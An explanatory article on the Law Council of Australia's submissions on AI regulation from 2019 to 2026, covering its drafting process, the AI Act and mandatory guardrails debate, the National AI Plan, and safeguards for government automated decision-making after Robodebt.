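# The Law Council of Australia's submissions on AI regulation and guardrails

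## The Law Council and how it makes its AI submissions

The Law Council of Australia (the Law Council) is the national body of the Australian legal profession. It dates from 1933, has its secretariat in Canberra, and advises governments, courts and federal agencies on how to improve the law. Since 2019 it has given them written advice on artificial intelligence (AI) more than a dozen times, on questions from whether Australia needs a statute on AI to how courts should handle documents written with a chatbot. Most of this advice consists of submissions, which are responses to consultations run by government departments, parliamentary committees, commissions or courts.

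### Members, board and powers

The Law Council is a federation of 17 organisations, which it calls its constituent bodies. Sixteen are state and territory law societies and bar associations. Broadly, law societies represent solicitors and bar associations represent barristers, who specialise in court work. The seventeenth, Law Firms Australia, represents large firms.

A board of 23 directors governs the Law Council, according to its *About Us* page. Each constituent body has one director, and the directors elect six executive members. The board meets quarterly to set policy and priorities. Between meetings, the executive is responsible for policy, under a president who normally serves for one year (Tania Wolff in 2026).

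The Law Council put the number of lawyers it represents at more than 90,000 in August 2023, more than 104,000 in May 2024 and more than 110,000 in 2026. It represents them through its constituent bodies, and few of them will have had any part in a given submission on AI.

The Law Council can lodge submissions, and its representatives can give evidence to parliamentary committees, but it cannot make law and nobody has to follow its advice. It also cannot discipline lawyers who misuse AI, which is the job of state and territory regulators. In December 2024, three state bodies published a joint statement on what regulators expect of lawyers who use AI tools. The Law Society of New South Wales's *Review of Digital Practices and Procedures* (2025) lists them as the Law Society itself, Victoria's Legal Services Board and Commissioner, and Western Australia's Legal Practice Board. The Law Society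 of New South Wales is also a constituent body of the Law Council, so at least one member has a regulatory role that the Law Council lacks.

### From consultation to submission

A submission begins when a public body opens a consultation. The *Policy Portal* page of the Law Council of Australia describes a members' website where the Law Council lists open inquiries. Constituent bodies, the chairs of its specialist committees and the executive members of its sections can log in to see the list. A section is a group of lawyers who work in one broad field, such as business law.

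Constituent bodies and committees then send in their views. The Law Society of NSW consults its own committees, then writes to the Law Council's chief executive, James Popple. Its letter *Opportunities and impacts arising out of the uptake of artificial intelligence* (2024) is dated 8 May 2024, 12 days before the Law Council lodged the national submission. The Society sent *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) on 27 September that year, also 12 days before the national submission. In 2023 and 2026 the gap was about a month.

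The secretariat drafts a single text from these contributions and the Law Council's earlier work. The Law Council's *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), for example, draws on submissions from 2022, 2024 and 2025 as well as new material. The executive is responsible for policy between the board's quarterly meetings, so a submission due within weeks can presumably go out without a vote of the full board. The Law Council then lodges the text as one national position and publishes it, normally with a note thanking the contributors.

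Those notes show that a few members supply much of the material. The Law Society of NSW and the Law Institute of Victoria, which is Victoria's law society, both contributed to five submissions: those from August 2023 and May 2024, the October 2024 one described in the Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024), and two from 2026. At most four of the 17 constituent bodies contributed to any one of these submissions. The Victorian Bar was the only bar association thanked by name, and it was thanked once. A body that did not contribute may have agreed with the draft or had nothing to add, so its absence is not a sign of dissent.

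### How one letter became national policy

The Law Council's drafting process is clearest in its response to the Australian Government's June 2023 Discussion Paper, "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia". The Law Society of NSW sent its views on 17 July 2023 in a letter, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), which said that safe and responsible AI "requires an interoperable framework that will enable Australian organisations to innovate". Interoperable here means able to work alongside the rules of other countries.

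The Law Council lodged its own submission on 17 August 2023 and later attached it to *Inquiry into the opportunities and impacts of the uptake of artificial intelligence* (2024), its submission to a Senate committee. Paragraph 23 of the 2023 text repeats the Society's phrase word for word, but omits "In our view" and splits the sentence in two. The Society had wanted innovation balanced with safeguards, whereas the Law Council made safeguards a separate requirement and listed intellectual property, confidential information and personal information among the things to protect. It also asked for consistent regulation without duplication.

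The Law Council borrowed much more than one sentence. The Society wanted the framework to be flexible, scalable and future-proof, and wrote a short passage under each heading. The Law Council kept the headings and most of the text, with small additions. For example, the Society described Australian organisations as adopters and producers of AI, and the Law Council added "detectors of AI-misappropriation". The intellectual property points may have come from the Business Law Section's Intellectual Property Committee, which also contributed, but the published documents do not show whether they did.

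The Law Council did not adopt everything in the letter. The Society thought that Australia might do well, in the short term, to align with a common law system such as the United Kingdom's, and it doubted that the European Union's approach was flexible enough for such a fast-changing technology. The Law Council declined to back any foreign model "at this stage" and recommended an approach tailored to Australia's constitution, existing regulation and market.

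Other ideas took longer to appear. The Society argued in 2023 that upfront bans are unnecessary where harm is likely to be detected quickly, money can compensate for the loss, and the prospect of damages and substantial penalties gives companies a reason to manage the risk. In May 2024 the Law Council told the Senate committee, more cautiously, that a "detect and respond" model "can reduce the need for upfront restriction or prohibition".

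### Positions that all members can accept

The Law Council's submissions have to be acceptable to 17 bodies, whose members act for banks and for people in debt, and for government agencies and the people challenging them. The easiest way to reach agreement is to keep the principles nobody opposes, attach conditions to contentious proposals, and drop any preference that only one body holds. The handling of the UK suggestion fits this pattern, although the other contributors may simply have had better arguments. The pattern may also explain why the Law Council supported stronger regulation in 2023 only "where there is evidence" that existing law falls short.

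Some of the compromise happens before advice reaches the Law Council. Four committees of the Law Society of NSW worked on its 2025 advice about AI in the Federal Court. *The latest developments in law reform advocacy August 2025* (LSJ, 2025), an article in the Society's journal, reports that practitioners disagreed about how prescriptive the court should be but generally favoured a hybrid approach based on guiding principles.

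The process sometimes produces a stronger position than the mildest one available. In 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, asked for advice on a new disclosure duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decision-making (ADM) in their privacy policies. ADM means using a computer program, with or without AI, to make a decision or help make it. The duty covers decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests, and the OAIC wanted to know whether a person's vulnerability makes such an effect more likely.

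In its letter *Guidance for Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026), the Law Society of NSW answered that vulnerability is not relevant to that question of statutory interpretation, though it should influence how an organisation gives notice. The Law Council disagreed and included vulnerability among the factors that increase the likelihood of an effect. Elsewhere in its submission, the Law Council used the Society's wording almost unchanged, including the advice that people should learn about ADM at the time of the decision, since few will have read the privacy policy beforehand.

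The Law Council can also give more than one line of reasoning for a conclusion. The OAIC had described a job site whose algorithm preferentially shows an engineering vacancy to men, and asked whether a woman's failure to receive the advertisement counts as a "decision". The Law Council concluded, on balance, that it does. It set out "one view", in which the algorithm's choice is itself the decision, and "another view", in which the algorithm does something closely related to the employer's decision. Either view would bring the case within the new duty. The Law Council acknowledged that a Federal Court majority had required a human mental process for a reviewable decision under a different statute, and that a reader could reach the majority's conclusion here.

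A constituent body can lodge a separate submission. The Law Society of Western Australia did so with *Submission to Federal Court AI Project Group* (2025), dated 11 June, the same month as the Law Council's submission to that court.

### Submissions by sections

The Law Council's sections also publish submissions, which may not represent the Law Council itself. The Business Law Section has 14 specialist committees and working groups and, according to the Law Council's *Our Committees* page, is often asked "to make or assist in making submissions for the Law Council". But the section's *About the Section* page gives its purpose as being "an objective and independent national body" of experts. The Law Council's *Resources* page also distinguishes the two kinds of document, referring to "Law Council of Australia and Section submissions".

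*Copyright and artificial intelligence* (2025), lodged on 10 December 2025, is the main example of an AI submission that states a committee's position rather than the Law Council's. In it, the Intellectual Property Committee of the Business Law Section described legal and practical problems and said that the choice between reform options is a matter for developers, users, creators and rights holders. This does not show that the Law Council as a whole is neutral on copyright and AI. Five Business Law Section committees, including the Intellectual Property Committee, contributed to the August 2023 submission, but the Law Council lodged it in its own name and the views are the Law Council's.

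### The main AI submissions, 2019 to 2026

All of these are the Law Council's own except the one from December 2025.

- Mid-2019: *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science, on a proposed ethics framework.
- June 2022: to the Digital Technology Taskforce in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, on regulating ADM and AI.
- 17 August 2023: *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, on the Discussion Paper.
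- 20 May 2024: to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, on the opportunities and risks of AI.
- 9 October 2024: *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), to the same department, on its Proposals Paper of September 2024.
- 22 October 2024: to a Senate committee, on the privacy bill that created the ADM disclosure duty.
- 24 January 2025: to the Attorney-General's Department, on government use of ADM, with recommendations that the Law Council repeated in July 2026.
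- 16 June 2025: *Artificial Intelligence Use in the Federal Court of Australia* (2025), to the court, on generative AI in litigation (a later Law Council footnote gives 13 June).
- 29 September 2025: *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), to the Productivity Commission, on its interim report.
- 10 December 2025: the Business Law Section committee's submission on copyright.
- 6 February 2026: *2026–27 Pre-Budget Submission* (2026), to the Treasury, in part to seek funds for AI training in small businesses, including small law practices.
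- 20 April 2026: *Guidance Note* (2026), to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, on generative AI in its cases.
- 2026: *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines*, to the OAIC, on an April draft about what agencies should publish on their use of AI and ADM.
- 3 July 2026: to the OAIC, on the ADM disclosure duty.

The Law Council has also asked the Federal Court to cover AI in a proposed practice note for people who represent themselves, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court practice note for in-person litigants should address AI, case management*. A practice note sets out a court's instructions to parties and lawyers on how to conduct proceedings. The Law Council's submissions have narrowed in subject since 2023 and 2024, when it was mostly advising on how to regulate AI across the economy. None of the four submissions listed for 2026 is about a general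 scheme.

### How Australia regulated AI in 2023

When the government published the Discussion Paper, Australia had no statute specifically about AI. The Law Council, summarising the paper, described three kinds of rule that Australia relied on instead. General laws on consumer protection, online safety, privacy and crime applied regardless of the technology used, so a company whose chatbot misled a customer faced the same consumer law as one whose salesperson did. Some industries also had their own rules, such as those on therapeutic goods, financial services, food safety and motor vehicles. Finally, there were voluntary ethics principles for organisations that design or use AI.

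The voluntary principles are an example of soft law, meaning codes, principles and guidance that no court enforces. They came out of a 2019 consultation in which Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, proposed eight core principles for the ethical use of AI outside the military. According to its July 2019 news item *Artificial Intelligence*, the Law Council recommended "an enforceable, rights-based foundation" with effective regulation and oversight. But the framework the government published in November 2019 was voluntary.

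In 2023 the Law Council thought that soft law, such as guidance and voluntary codes, came with more risk, more uncertainty, less transparency and too little accountability. A voluntary code depends on organisations adopting it and complying, so the Law Council considered such codes unlikely to be appropriate where conduct could cause significant harm and the people responsible have little incentive to prevent it. It accepted that the flexibility of soft law has value. Supporters argue that AI is new, that nobody knows how it will develop, and that officials can revise guidance faster than parliament can amend a statute.

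The Law Council also saw a difficulty with binding rules. Legislators who regulate a fast-moving industry in advance have to separate harmful conduct from neutral or useful conduct, and the Law Council doubted that anyone could yet do this with confidence.

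## Deciding whether Australia needs an AI law

In its August 2023 submission, the Law Council of Australia recommended binding rules for AI, but not a single comprehensive AI Act like the one the European Union was then drafting. Because rules are difficult to write in advance, it asked the government to extend existing laws and add narrower new ones where there was evidence of a gap.

The question came up again in September 2024, when the government proposed ten mandatory duties for high-risk AI. The Law Council supported mandatory duties but still opposed an AI Act. In December 2025 the government decided against both the duties and an Act.

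### The 2023 model

The Law Council put existing statutes first because they are flexible and already apply to a wide range of products and businesses. Parliament would amend them where they fell short and pass new, targeted legislation where necessary. This model still included mandatory standards and bans on particular uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks.

The Law Council gave three reasons why an AI Act would need significant revision in the short to medium term:

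- AI technology would change, possibly at an exponential rate.
- AI is embedded in a great many products.
- People's views about which uses of AI are acceptable would change.

These reasons also count against amending existing statutes, since the same changes would make any AI-specific amendments outdated. The Law Council hoped to avoid this with laws that state principles and are neutral about technology, as consumer law already is. But parliament could also write an AI Act in general terms and leave the details to regulations. The Law Council also thought the usual statutory review after five years would be too late for AI, and frequent revision is probably easier with one statute than with a dozen.

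Overlap seems to be a better argument against an Act. The Law Council wanted to avoid duplicating existing rules, and the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry later told a Senate inquiry that the EU AI Act and EU privacy law could impose duplicate requirements on business. The Law Council also pointed out that countries had not agreed on a regulatory model, and it doubted that any uniform approach would suit the range of issues AI raises.

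The Law Council recommended that the government set up a taskforce as soon as possible to find the gaps in existing law. Over 18 months, the taskforce would watch how binding laws worked in places such as the EU and China, and how softer approaches worked in Singapore and the United States. It would also review how AI affects the application and enforcement of federal and state laws, and could then recommend reforms and say how urgent they were. If the government had appointed the taskforce immediately, the study period would have ended in about February 2025. The Law Council wanted earlier action on known problems where there was evidence that existing law could not deal with them.

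### Why the size of the provider should not matter

The Law Council opposed limiting the burden of regulation by applying it only to large AI companies, unless there were clear and compelling reasons to do so. Its main objection was that people deserve protection whether they deal with a large provider or a small one, and that harm to even one person can be major if it breaches a fundamental right.

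The other objections to size-based rules were more practical. A small provider can grow quickly, as ChatGPT's rise showed, so rules aimed at today's large firms may miss the next source of harm. Many large organisations had already adopted voluntary measures, which smaller ones may lack the resources or incentive to copy. Size-based rules could also distort competition, discourage investment in Australia, or push customers towards smaller products that are more prone to cause harm. Any threshold might be arbitrary, and it might be hard to apply because the regulator would need information that companies may not volunteer.

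The Law Council acknowledged that a law could let an official body designate fast-growing applications for extra regulation. But it thought this would create its own uncertainty, because a company would not know whether or when the rules would apply to it.

### Facial recognition and social scoring

The Law Council thought some uses of AI needed attention in the short term, such as facial recognition, social scoring, and AI-generated fakes and scams.

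The Law Council was concerned that police had started using facial recognition before there were adequate laws to govern it. The Australian Federal Police and the police forces of New South Wales, Queensland and Victoria had used Clearview AI, a service with a database of faces taken from social media. A 2019 bill would have given federal authorities a legal basis for matching faces against a government database. A parliamentary committee wanted the bill redrafted with better privacy and human rights safeguards, and the bill lapsed in 2022. According to media reports cited by the Law Council, work on the database continued anyway.

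The Law Council supported, in principle, a statute to make facial recognition lawful and compatible with human rights. It referred to a model law by the Human Technology Institute, a research body at the University of Technology Sydney. The Law Council thought a moratorium would be prudent until such a framework existed, similar to the one the Australian Human Rights Commission had recommended in 2021 for biometric technologies, including facial recognition, in high-risk areas of decision-making.

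Social scoring means using AI surveillance to rate citizens against a social or moral standard, with the rating affecting how others treat them. The Law Council called it "a fundamental violation of the right to privacy and reputation", and warned of discrimination and of punishment without a crime. But it said only that the government could consider a prohibition with exceptions, like the one in the draft EU AI Act. It distinguished social scoring from credit scores, which lenders use to judge whether someone is likely to repay a loan, and which the Privacy Act already regulates.

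### When a ban is unnecessary

In arguing for early restrictions, the Law Council called for a "precautionary approach", which normally means acting before there is proof of harm. This is hard to reconcile with its view, in the same submission, that many AI risks could be handled by a "detect and respond" approach, in which organisations monitor their systems and deal with problems quickly. On that view, upfront bans are not justified "in most cases".

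The Law Council set out four conditions under which a ban may be unnecessary:

- People are likely to detect a significant harm promptly.
- Money is an appropriate remedy for those affected.
- Penalties are suitably large.
- Recovery of damages or penalties is likely enough to give organisations an incentive to reduce the risk.

The Law Council's submission of May 2024 describes a wrongful arrest that is a good test of these conditions. Police arrested Robert Williams, an African American man from Detroit, for larceny after a facial recognition system misidentified him, and he spent hours in custody. The Law Council attributed the error to training data with a disproportionate number of white men, which made the system less accurate for other faces.

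The first condition is only partly met. Someone who is wrongly arrested knows about the arrest, but may not know that software suggested their name. The Law Council suggested that transparency requirements could help people trace a harm to a particular AI system. Without them, perhaps only the police and the supplier would know what went wrong.

Money can cover lost wages and legal fees, but it does not give back time in custody or fully repair a reputation. Whether penalties are large enough depends on the statute, and in 2023 the Law Council thought that police were using facial recognition without a suitable legal framework. The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet because, as the Law Council noted, people often lack the resources to challenge alleged abuses of AI, and anyone who sues has to take on a police force or a technology supplier.

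Police facial recognition fails the Law Council's test, which fits with its support for a moratorium. The two parts of the submission are compatible if "detect and respond" is the default and bans are for uses that fail the conditions. New uses are a problem because nobody can be sure in advance that victims will notice a harm or recover damages for it, and the Law Council did not say who should have to show that they will before a system goes into use. A precautionary rule would put that burden on the developer or the organisation using the system, whereas "detect and respond" would mostly let the use go ahead.

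### The Senate inquiry

The Law Council still opposed an AI Act when it wrote to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 20 May 2024, two months after the European Parliament adopted the EU AI Act. It thought a single statute of this kind was not appropriate for Australia, but that the government could draw on the EU's work on levels of risk.

The Law Council saw identifying high-risk settings as a first step. The government could then decide whether each setting needed changes to general laws, such as those on privacy, discrimination, health care and financial services, or "in specific cases" a dedicated statute. The Law Council also wanted the rules to focus on characteristics that make AI hard to regulate, such as its ability to adapt and act autonomously, rather than on each new product.

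The submission also updated the taskforce proposal. In February 2024 the government had announced an expert group to advise on testing, transparency, accountability and options for high-risk AI. The group was appointed only until 30 June, and the Law Council asked for something longer-term.

The Law Council also gave oral evidence at a public hearing in Canberra on 16 July 2024. The committee's final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), lists five Law Council witnesses: Fabian Horton, Angus Lang SC, Peter Leonard, Olga Ganopolsky and policy lawyer John Farrell. Horton, who chaired the Law Council's Futures Committee, tabled an opening statement. Lang, Leonard and Ganopolsky came from its intellectual property, media and privacy committees.

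### Ten guardrails and three options

The government published more detailed plans before the committee reported. In September 2024 it released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*. A guardrail is a duty on organisations that develop or deploy AI. The ten guardrails would require them to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, including a strategy for complying with the rules;
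2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of data;
4. test models and systems, and monitor them after deployment;
5. make meaningful human oversight possible;
6. tell users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
7. let affected people challenge the use of AI or its results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain;
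9. keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance;
10. carry out assessments that show and certify compliance.

The first of the two groups of AI these duties would apply to was AI whose intended or foreseeable uses are high-risk. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed to identify these uses with principles rather than a fixed list. An organisation would consider possible harm to people's human rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups of people, and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law. It would also consider how severe and extensive the harm could be. A system that ranks job applicants might therefore qualify, but one that sorts a company's stock photographs would not.

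The second group was general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use or adapt for many purposes, including ones the developer did not foresee. A test based on intended use does not work well for these models. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all of them, but asked whether a measure of technical capability would be a better way to decide which are high-risk.

There were three options for putting the guardrails into law. Option 1 was to add them to existing laws, one area at a time. Option 2 was to pass a framework statute that would define the guardrails and when they apply, and to amend existing laws so that current regulators could enforce them. Option 3 was to pass a new AI Act for the whole economy.

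The department also gave reasons to doubt that existing law was enough. As the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence summarised them, many laws are based on the assumption that a human acts or decides, so it can be unclear how they apply to AI developers and deployers. People may also be unable to seek redress if they cannot find out how a system was built or used.

### What changed in the Law Council's position

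The consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility*, an article by Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) for the law firm MinterEllison.

In the summary of its 9 October submission, the Law Council said that mandatory guardrails "across the AI supply chain and throughout the AI lifecycle" could effectively reduce harm. It preferred them to a comprehensive AI-specific Act "at this early stage". It also saw merit in limiting AI-specific laws to high-risk and general-purpose AI until there had been a more meaningful review, with more evidence and international examples.

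Much of this was already in the 2023 submission, in which the Law Council asked for mandatory standards, accountability from the original developer to the final supplier, and a period of study before any wider reform. It still opposed an AI Act, but changed its wording from "at this time" to "at this early stage".

The Law Council's position did change in three ways. First, it was now responding to a specific set of duties, and it accepted that making them mandatory could work. Second, it named general-purpose AI alongside high-risk uses as suitable for AI-specific law, whereas its short-term priority in 2023 had been high-risk technology and applications. Third, it put more weight on prevention. In 2023 it had recommended "detect and respond" for many risks, but in a second summary it agreed with the government's risk-based approach "with an emphasis on preventative measures".

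Neither summary says which of the three options the Law Council preferred. Its opposition to an AI Act rules out Option 3, at least for now. Option 2 seems closest to its position, because it would create one set of guardrails and leave enforcement to existing laws and regulators, but Option 1 is also consistent with what the Law Council wrote. The Law Society of NSW had advised the Law Council that a principles-based definition of high-risk AI would be flexible and adaptable.

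### The case for an AI Act

Supporters of Option 3 wanted one body to be responsible for the whole economy. *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), by the think tank Per Capita, recommended an Australian AI Act with an AI Commissioner to regulate under it. The think tank also wanted a list of the specific activities that count as high-risk. A list is less flexible than a set of principles, but it makes it easier for a business or an affected person to see whether the law applies.

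The Human Rights Law Centre recommended a model similar to the EU AI Act and stressed transparency. It told the Senate inquiry that the EU requires developers and deployers to keep detailed documentation, and that this is essential for public oversight. The Law Council's "detect and respond" approach also depends on transparency, because people must be able to trace a harm to an AI system.

Other witnesses and submitters were closer to the Law Council. The broadcaster SBS thought standalone legislation was not necessarily needed, because relevant frameworks already existed. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, wanted to adapt existing laws where appropriate, then regulate any gaps. The government had found a similar division in its 2023 consultation, where industry groups tended to prefer strengthening existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new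 laws or an AI Act. The Law Council was closer to industry on the form of regulation, though it wanted mandatory rules.

The two sides were closer in practice than the argument over an "AI Act" made them seem. Option 3 would have applied the guardrails only to high-risk and general-purpose AI, where the Law Council was willing to accept AI-specific law. They still disagreed mainly about who would enforce the duties, and what would happen in areas where no existing regulator had the power to act. One Act could cover those areas from the start, whereas separate amendments would require somebody to notice each gap and persuade parliament to fill it.

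In November 2024, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence sided with the supporters of an Act. Its first recommendation was for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses, in line with Option 3. Its second was to define high-risk AI using both general principles and a non-exhaustive list of examples, and its third was to include general-purpose models, including large language models, on that list.

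This was the opposite of the Law Council's advice on the main question. The committee had used the submission to describe UK and US policy, but did not cite it in the passage comparing an AI Act with existing law. Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds also disagreed with the majority. In their *Dissenting report*, they accepted that AI governance was a major policy challenge but wanted protections that did not infringe on the opportunities AI presents.

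### What happened to the guardrails

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Australia would not have a standalone AI Act, and the proposed guardrails would not become mandatory, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. The country would keep relying on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection, copyright, work and online safety. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* describes the Plan as a shift from a more safety-oriented strategy towards investment and economics.

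Critics thought the government had given up too much. The advocacy group Digital Rights Watch wanted separate AI legislation. Its *Media Release* (2025) welcomed the prospect of stronger regulators and privacy reform, but pointed out that these were aspirations, not firm commitments. In the University of Melbourne's *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, academics said that abandoning the guardrails was out of step with public opinion.

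The government replied to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026. It grouped the three recommendations on an AI Act with several others under the heading of safety and regulation, and did not say whether it accepted or rejected them. The Australian Government (2026) said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and that it was watching for areas where further action was needed.

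It also described the new Australian AI Safety Institute, which has A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26. The institute will test advanced models and help ministers, agencies and regulators keep the law up to date, but it "will not be a regulator". This work is part of what the Law Council wanted from its taskforce in 2023, but the taskforce was also meant to review federal and state laws and recommend specific reforms after 18 months.

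The Law Council therefore got the legal structure it had recommended, which relies first on existing laws and has no AI Act, but not the mandatory guardrails it had supported in October 2024. None of its main AI submissions since December 2025 responds to the Plan.

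## Using AI in government decisions, courts and legal work

When the government dropped its general guardrails in December 2025, it did not settle how its own agencies should use AI and automated decision-making (ADM). The Law Council has advised on this since June 2022 and wants binding rules. It has also advised courts on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound in response to a prompt. It supports rules for how lawyers and litigants use generative AI in court, but not a broad ban.

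### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt was a federal scheme that wrongly claimed debts from people who had received social security payments. Centrelink, the agency that makes those payments, introduced the automated system on a limited scale in July 2016 and in full that September.

The system compared the income people had reported to Centrelink with annual figures from the tax office. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year. But a person's entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, so averaging could produce a debt the person did not owe.

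Suppose a payment is worth $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. (These figures are invented, and the real rules were more complicated.) Ana works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns $2,000 in each, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives $500 a fortnight for the other 13, a total of $6,500, all of which she is entitled to.

Ana's annual income is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system assumes that she earned $1,000 in every fortnight she was on the payment, and works out her entitlement as:

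$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

It concludes that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, and she receives a bill for $5,850.

In May 2024 the Law Council noted that Robodebt was not an AI system, although its August 2023 submission had blamed the scheme for damaging public trust "in the use of AI". The distinction matters for drafting because a law limited to machine learning would not cover a scheme like Robodebt, which used arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

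In July 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a clear legal framework for automated decision-making in government services (recommendation 17.1). It also recommended that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions, looking at technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use (recommendation 17.2). The government accepted both in November 2023, but this committed it only to considering the changes. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

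### Eight safeguards for automated decisions

In June 2022, a year before the commission reported, the Law Council proposed its own framework in *Positioning Australia as a Leader in Digital Economy Regulation*. The paper accepted that automation can make government more efficient, consistent and accountable. It asked for eight safeguards, which the Law Council repeated in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Some would have been much more useful against Robodebt than others.

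- An audit of all current and proposed automation in government decisions. This would have put Robodebt on a list, but a list does not reveal a faulty method.
- Express authority in a statute, in standard wording, before an agency uses automation to exercise a legal power. General permission to use computers would not have helped. A requirement to get parliament's approval for income averaging might have.
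- An assessment of whether the system is suitable, before the agency starts using it. A test on a few people with irregular work would have exposed the false debts.
- Continuing governance by a team from several disciplines, with audits, testing and reports. This could have stopped the scheme early, because the July 2016 release had already produced many inaccuracies.
- Publication of the arrangements and the suitability assessment, in enough detail for outsiders to understand broadly how the system works. Welfare lawyers could then have challenged averaging sooner.
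- Notice to people affected by significant automation. Ana would have known that a computer was involved, but not why it was wrong.
- Reasons that a human can explain, with a full record of how the system reached its result. Ana would have seen that the system assumed she had earned $1,000 in fortnights when she earned nothing.
- Review, preferably by a person inside the agency. This would have helped Ana if the reviewer had looked at her payslips, but not if the reviewer had applied the same averaging rule.

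The suitability assessment and continuing governance would probably have protected the most people, since neither depends on complaints, which many people who rely on social security are poorly placed to make. The Law Council said that these people may be vulnerable, have low incomes or come from culturally and linguistically diverse communities, and that Robodebt restricted their access to review.

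But an agency can ignore its own checks. The Royal Commission found that officials rolled out Robodebt without properly evaluating the pilot and with "a number of unresolved problems". This is a good argument for the outside auditor in recommendation 17.2, which the Law Council supported in 2023 on the condition that the auditor had enough resources. In 2022 the Law Council had asked the government's Digital Technology Taskforce to consider models for a regulator.

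### When an automated output is a "decision"

People usually have rights to reasons and review when a "decision" has been made, and an automated output may not legally be one. The leading case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office sent Mr Pintarich a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum for his tax debt, including interest. He paid, and the office later told him that he still owed interest. An official had generated the letter by entering information into a computer template, but had not decided to waive the rest of the interest.

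Two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a reviewable decision requires a human mental process as well as an outward sign of the result, such as a letter. The third judge thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how technology has changed decision-making.

The majority's view could let an agency send out an official-looking result and then deny having decided anything. It could also leave people unable to challenge an output that no human had considered. This gap in review is only partial, however. The Law Council's July 2026 submission notes that people can also seek judicial review under the Constitution and the Judiciary Act, and that the Administrative Review Tribunal's statute defines "decision" very broadly. For criticism of *Pintarich*, the submission cites the Human Technology Institute's *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government*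 (2025).

In 2023 the Law Council wanted humans to scrutinise automated conclusions properly, so that those conclusions would count as decisions. This would meet the majority's test in *Pintarich*, but lose some of the speed of automation. The Law Council also cited an Australian Human Rights Commission proposal to amend the law so that "decision" includes one made using automation or AI. That seems better for high-volume systems, because people would keep their rights even if no official had looked at their case.

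Human involvement can also be nominal. The Law Council gave the example of an aged care assessment tool whose algorithm sets an applicant's funding band. Lawyers for older clients reported that caseworkers have little authority to depart from the result, even though the legislation may make them the decision-makers. The health department received 414 formal requests for review of the tool's results between 1 November 2025 and 23 January 2026. The Law Council wants regulators to ask whether a system is "a real and operative factor" in a decision, regardless of who formally makes it.

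### Algorithmic bias

The Law Council also made submissions to the Human Rights Commission's Human Rights and Technology project, which ended with a report in March 2021. The Law Council's later advice relies heavily on that report. In 2023, it quoted with approval the commission's recommendation that people with a right to reasons for a decision should also be able to get a technical explanation that an expert could check.

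The two bodies also agreed that one of the most significant risks of AI is algorithmic bias, a systematic error that produces unfair or discriminatory results, often because a system has learned from biased data. In the Law Council's main workplace example, an Amazon hiring algorithm favoured words such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often in men's résumés. Removing gender from the data would not have solved the problem, because these words acted as a proxy for gender.

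The Law Council was especially concerned about effects on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples and on culturally and linguistically diverse communities. It wanted agencies to explain what data they used to train a system and how they reduced bias, and wanted affected groups to help design systems where appropriate. It also recommended random audits by humans.

Audits are probably more useful here than reasons. A woman the Amazon system ranked low might learn that her résumé lacked certain words, but not that the same thing had happened to other women. An auditor can compare results across groups, although this may require sensitive information about their members.

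### Where federal reform stands

Progress since the Royal Commission has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department released its consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, in November 2024, a year after the government accepted the commission's recommendations. The Law Council replied in January 2025 with a submission of the same title. It called a consistent framework "imperative" and compared Robodebt with the Post Office Horizon scandal in the United Kingdom, where a public institution trusted faulty software and the problem took more than two decades to correct.

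There was still no binding framework in July 2026, when the Law Council asked for one again. That month, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities* (Carolino, 2026) reported that the government was considering a framework for automated decision-making. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is leading a federal move to regulate it.

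Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions and keep humans accountable, and would generally prevent them from automating discretionary judgements. Much of this matches the Law Council's list, but bills from independents rarely pass without government support.

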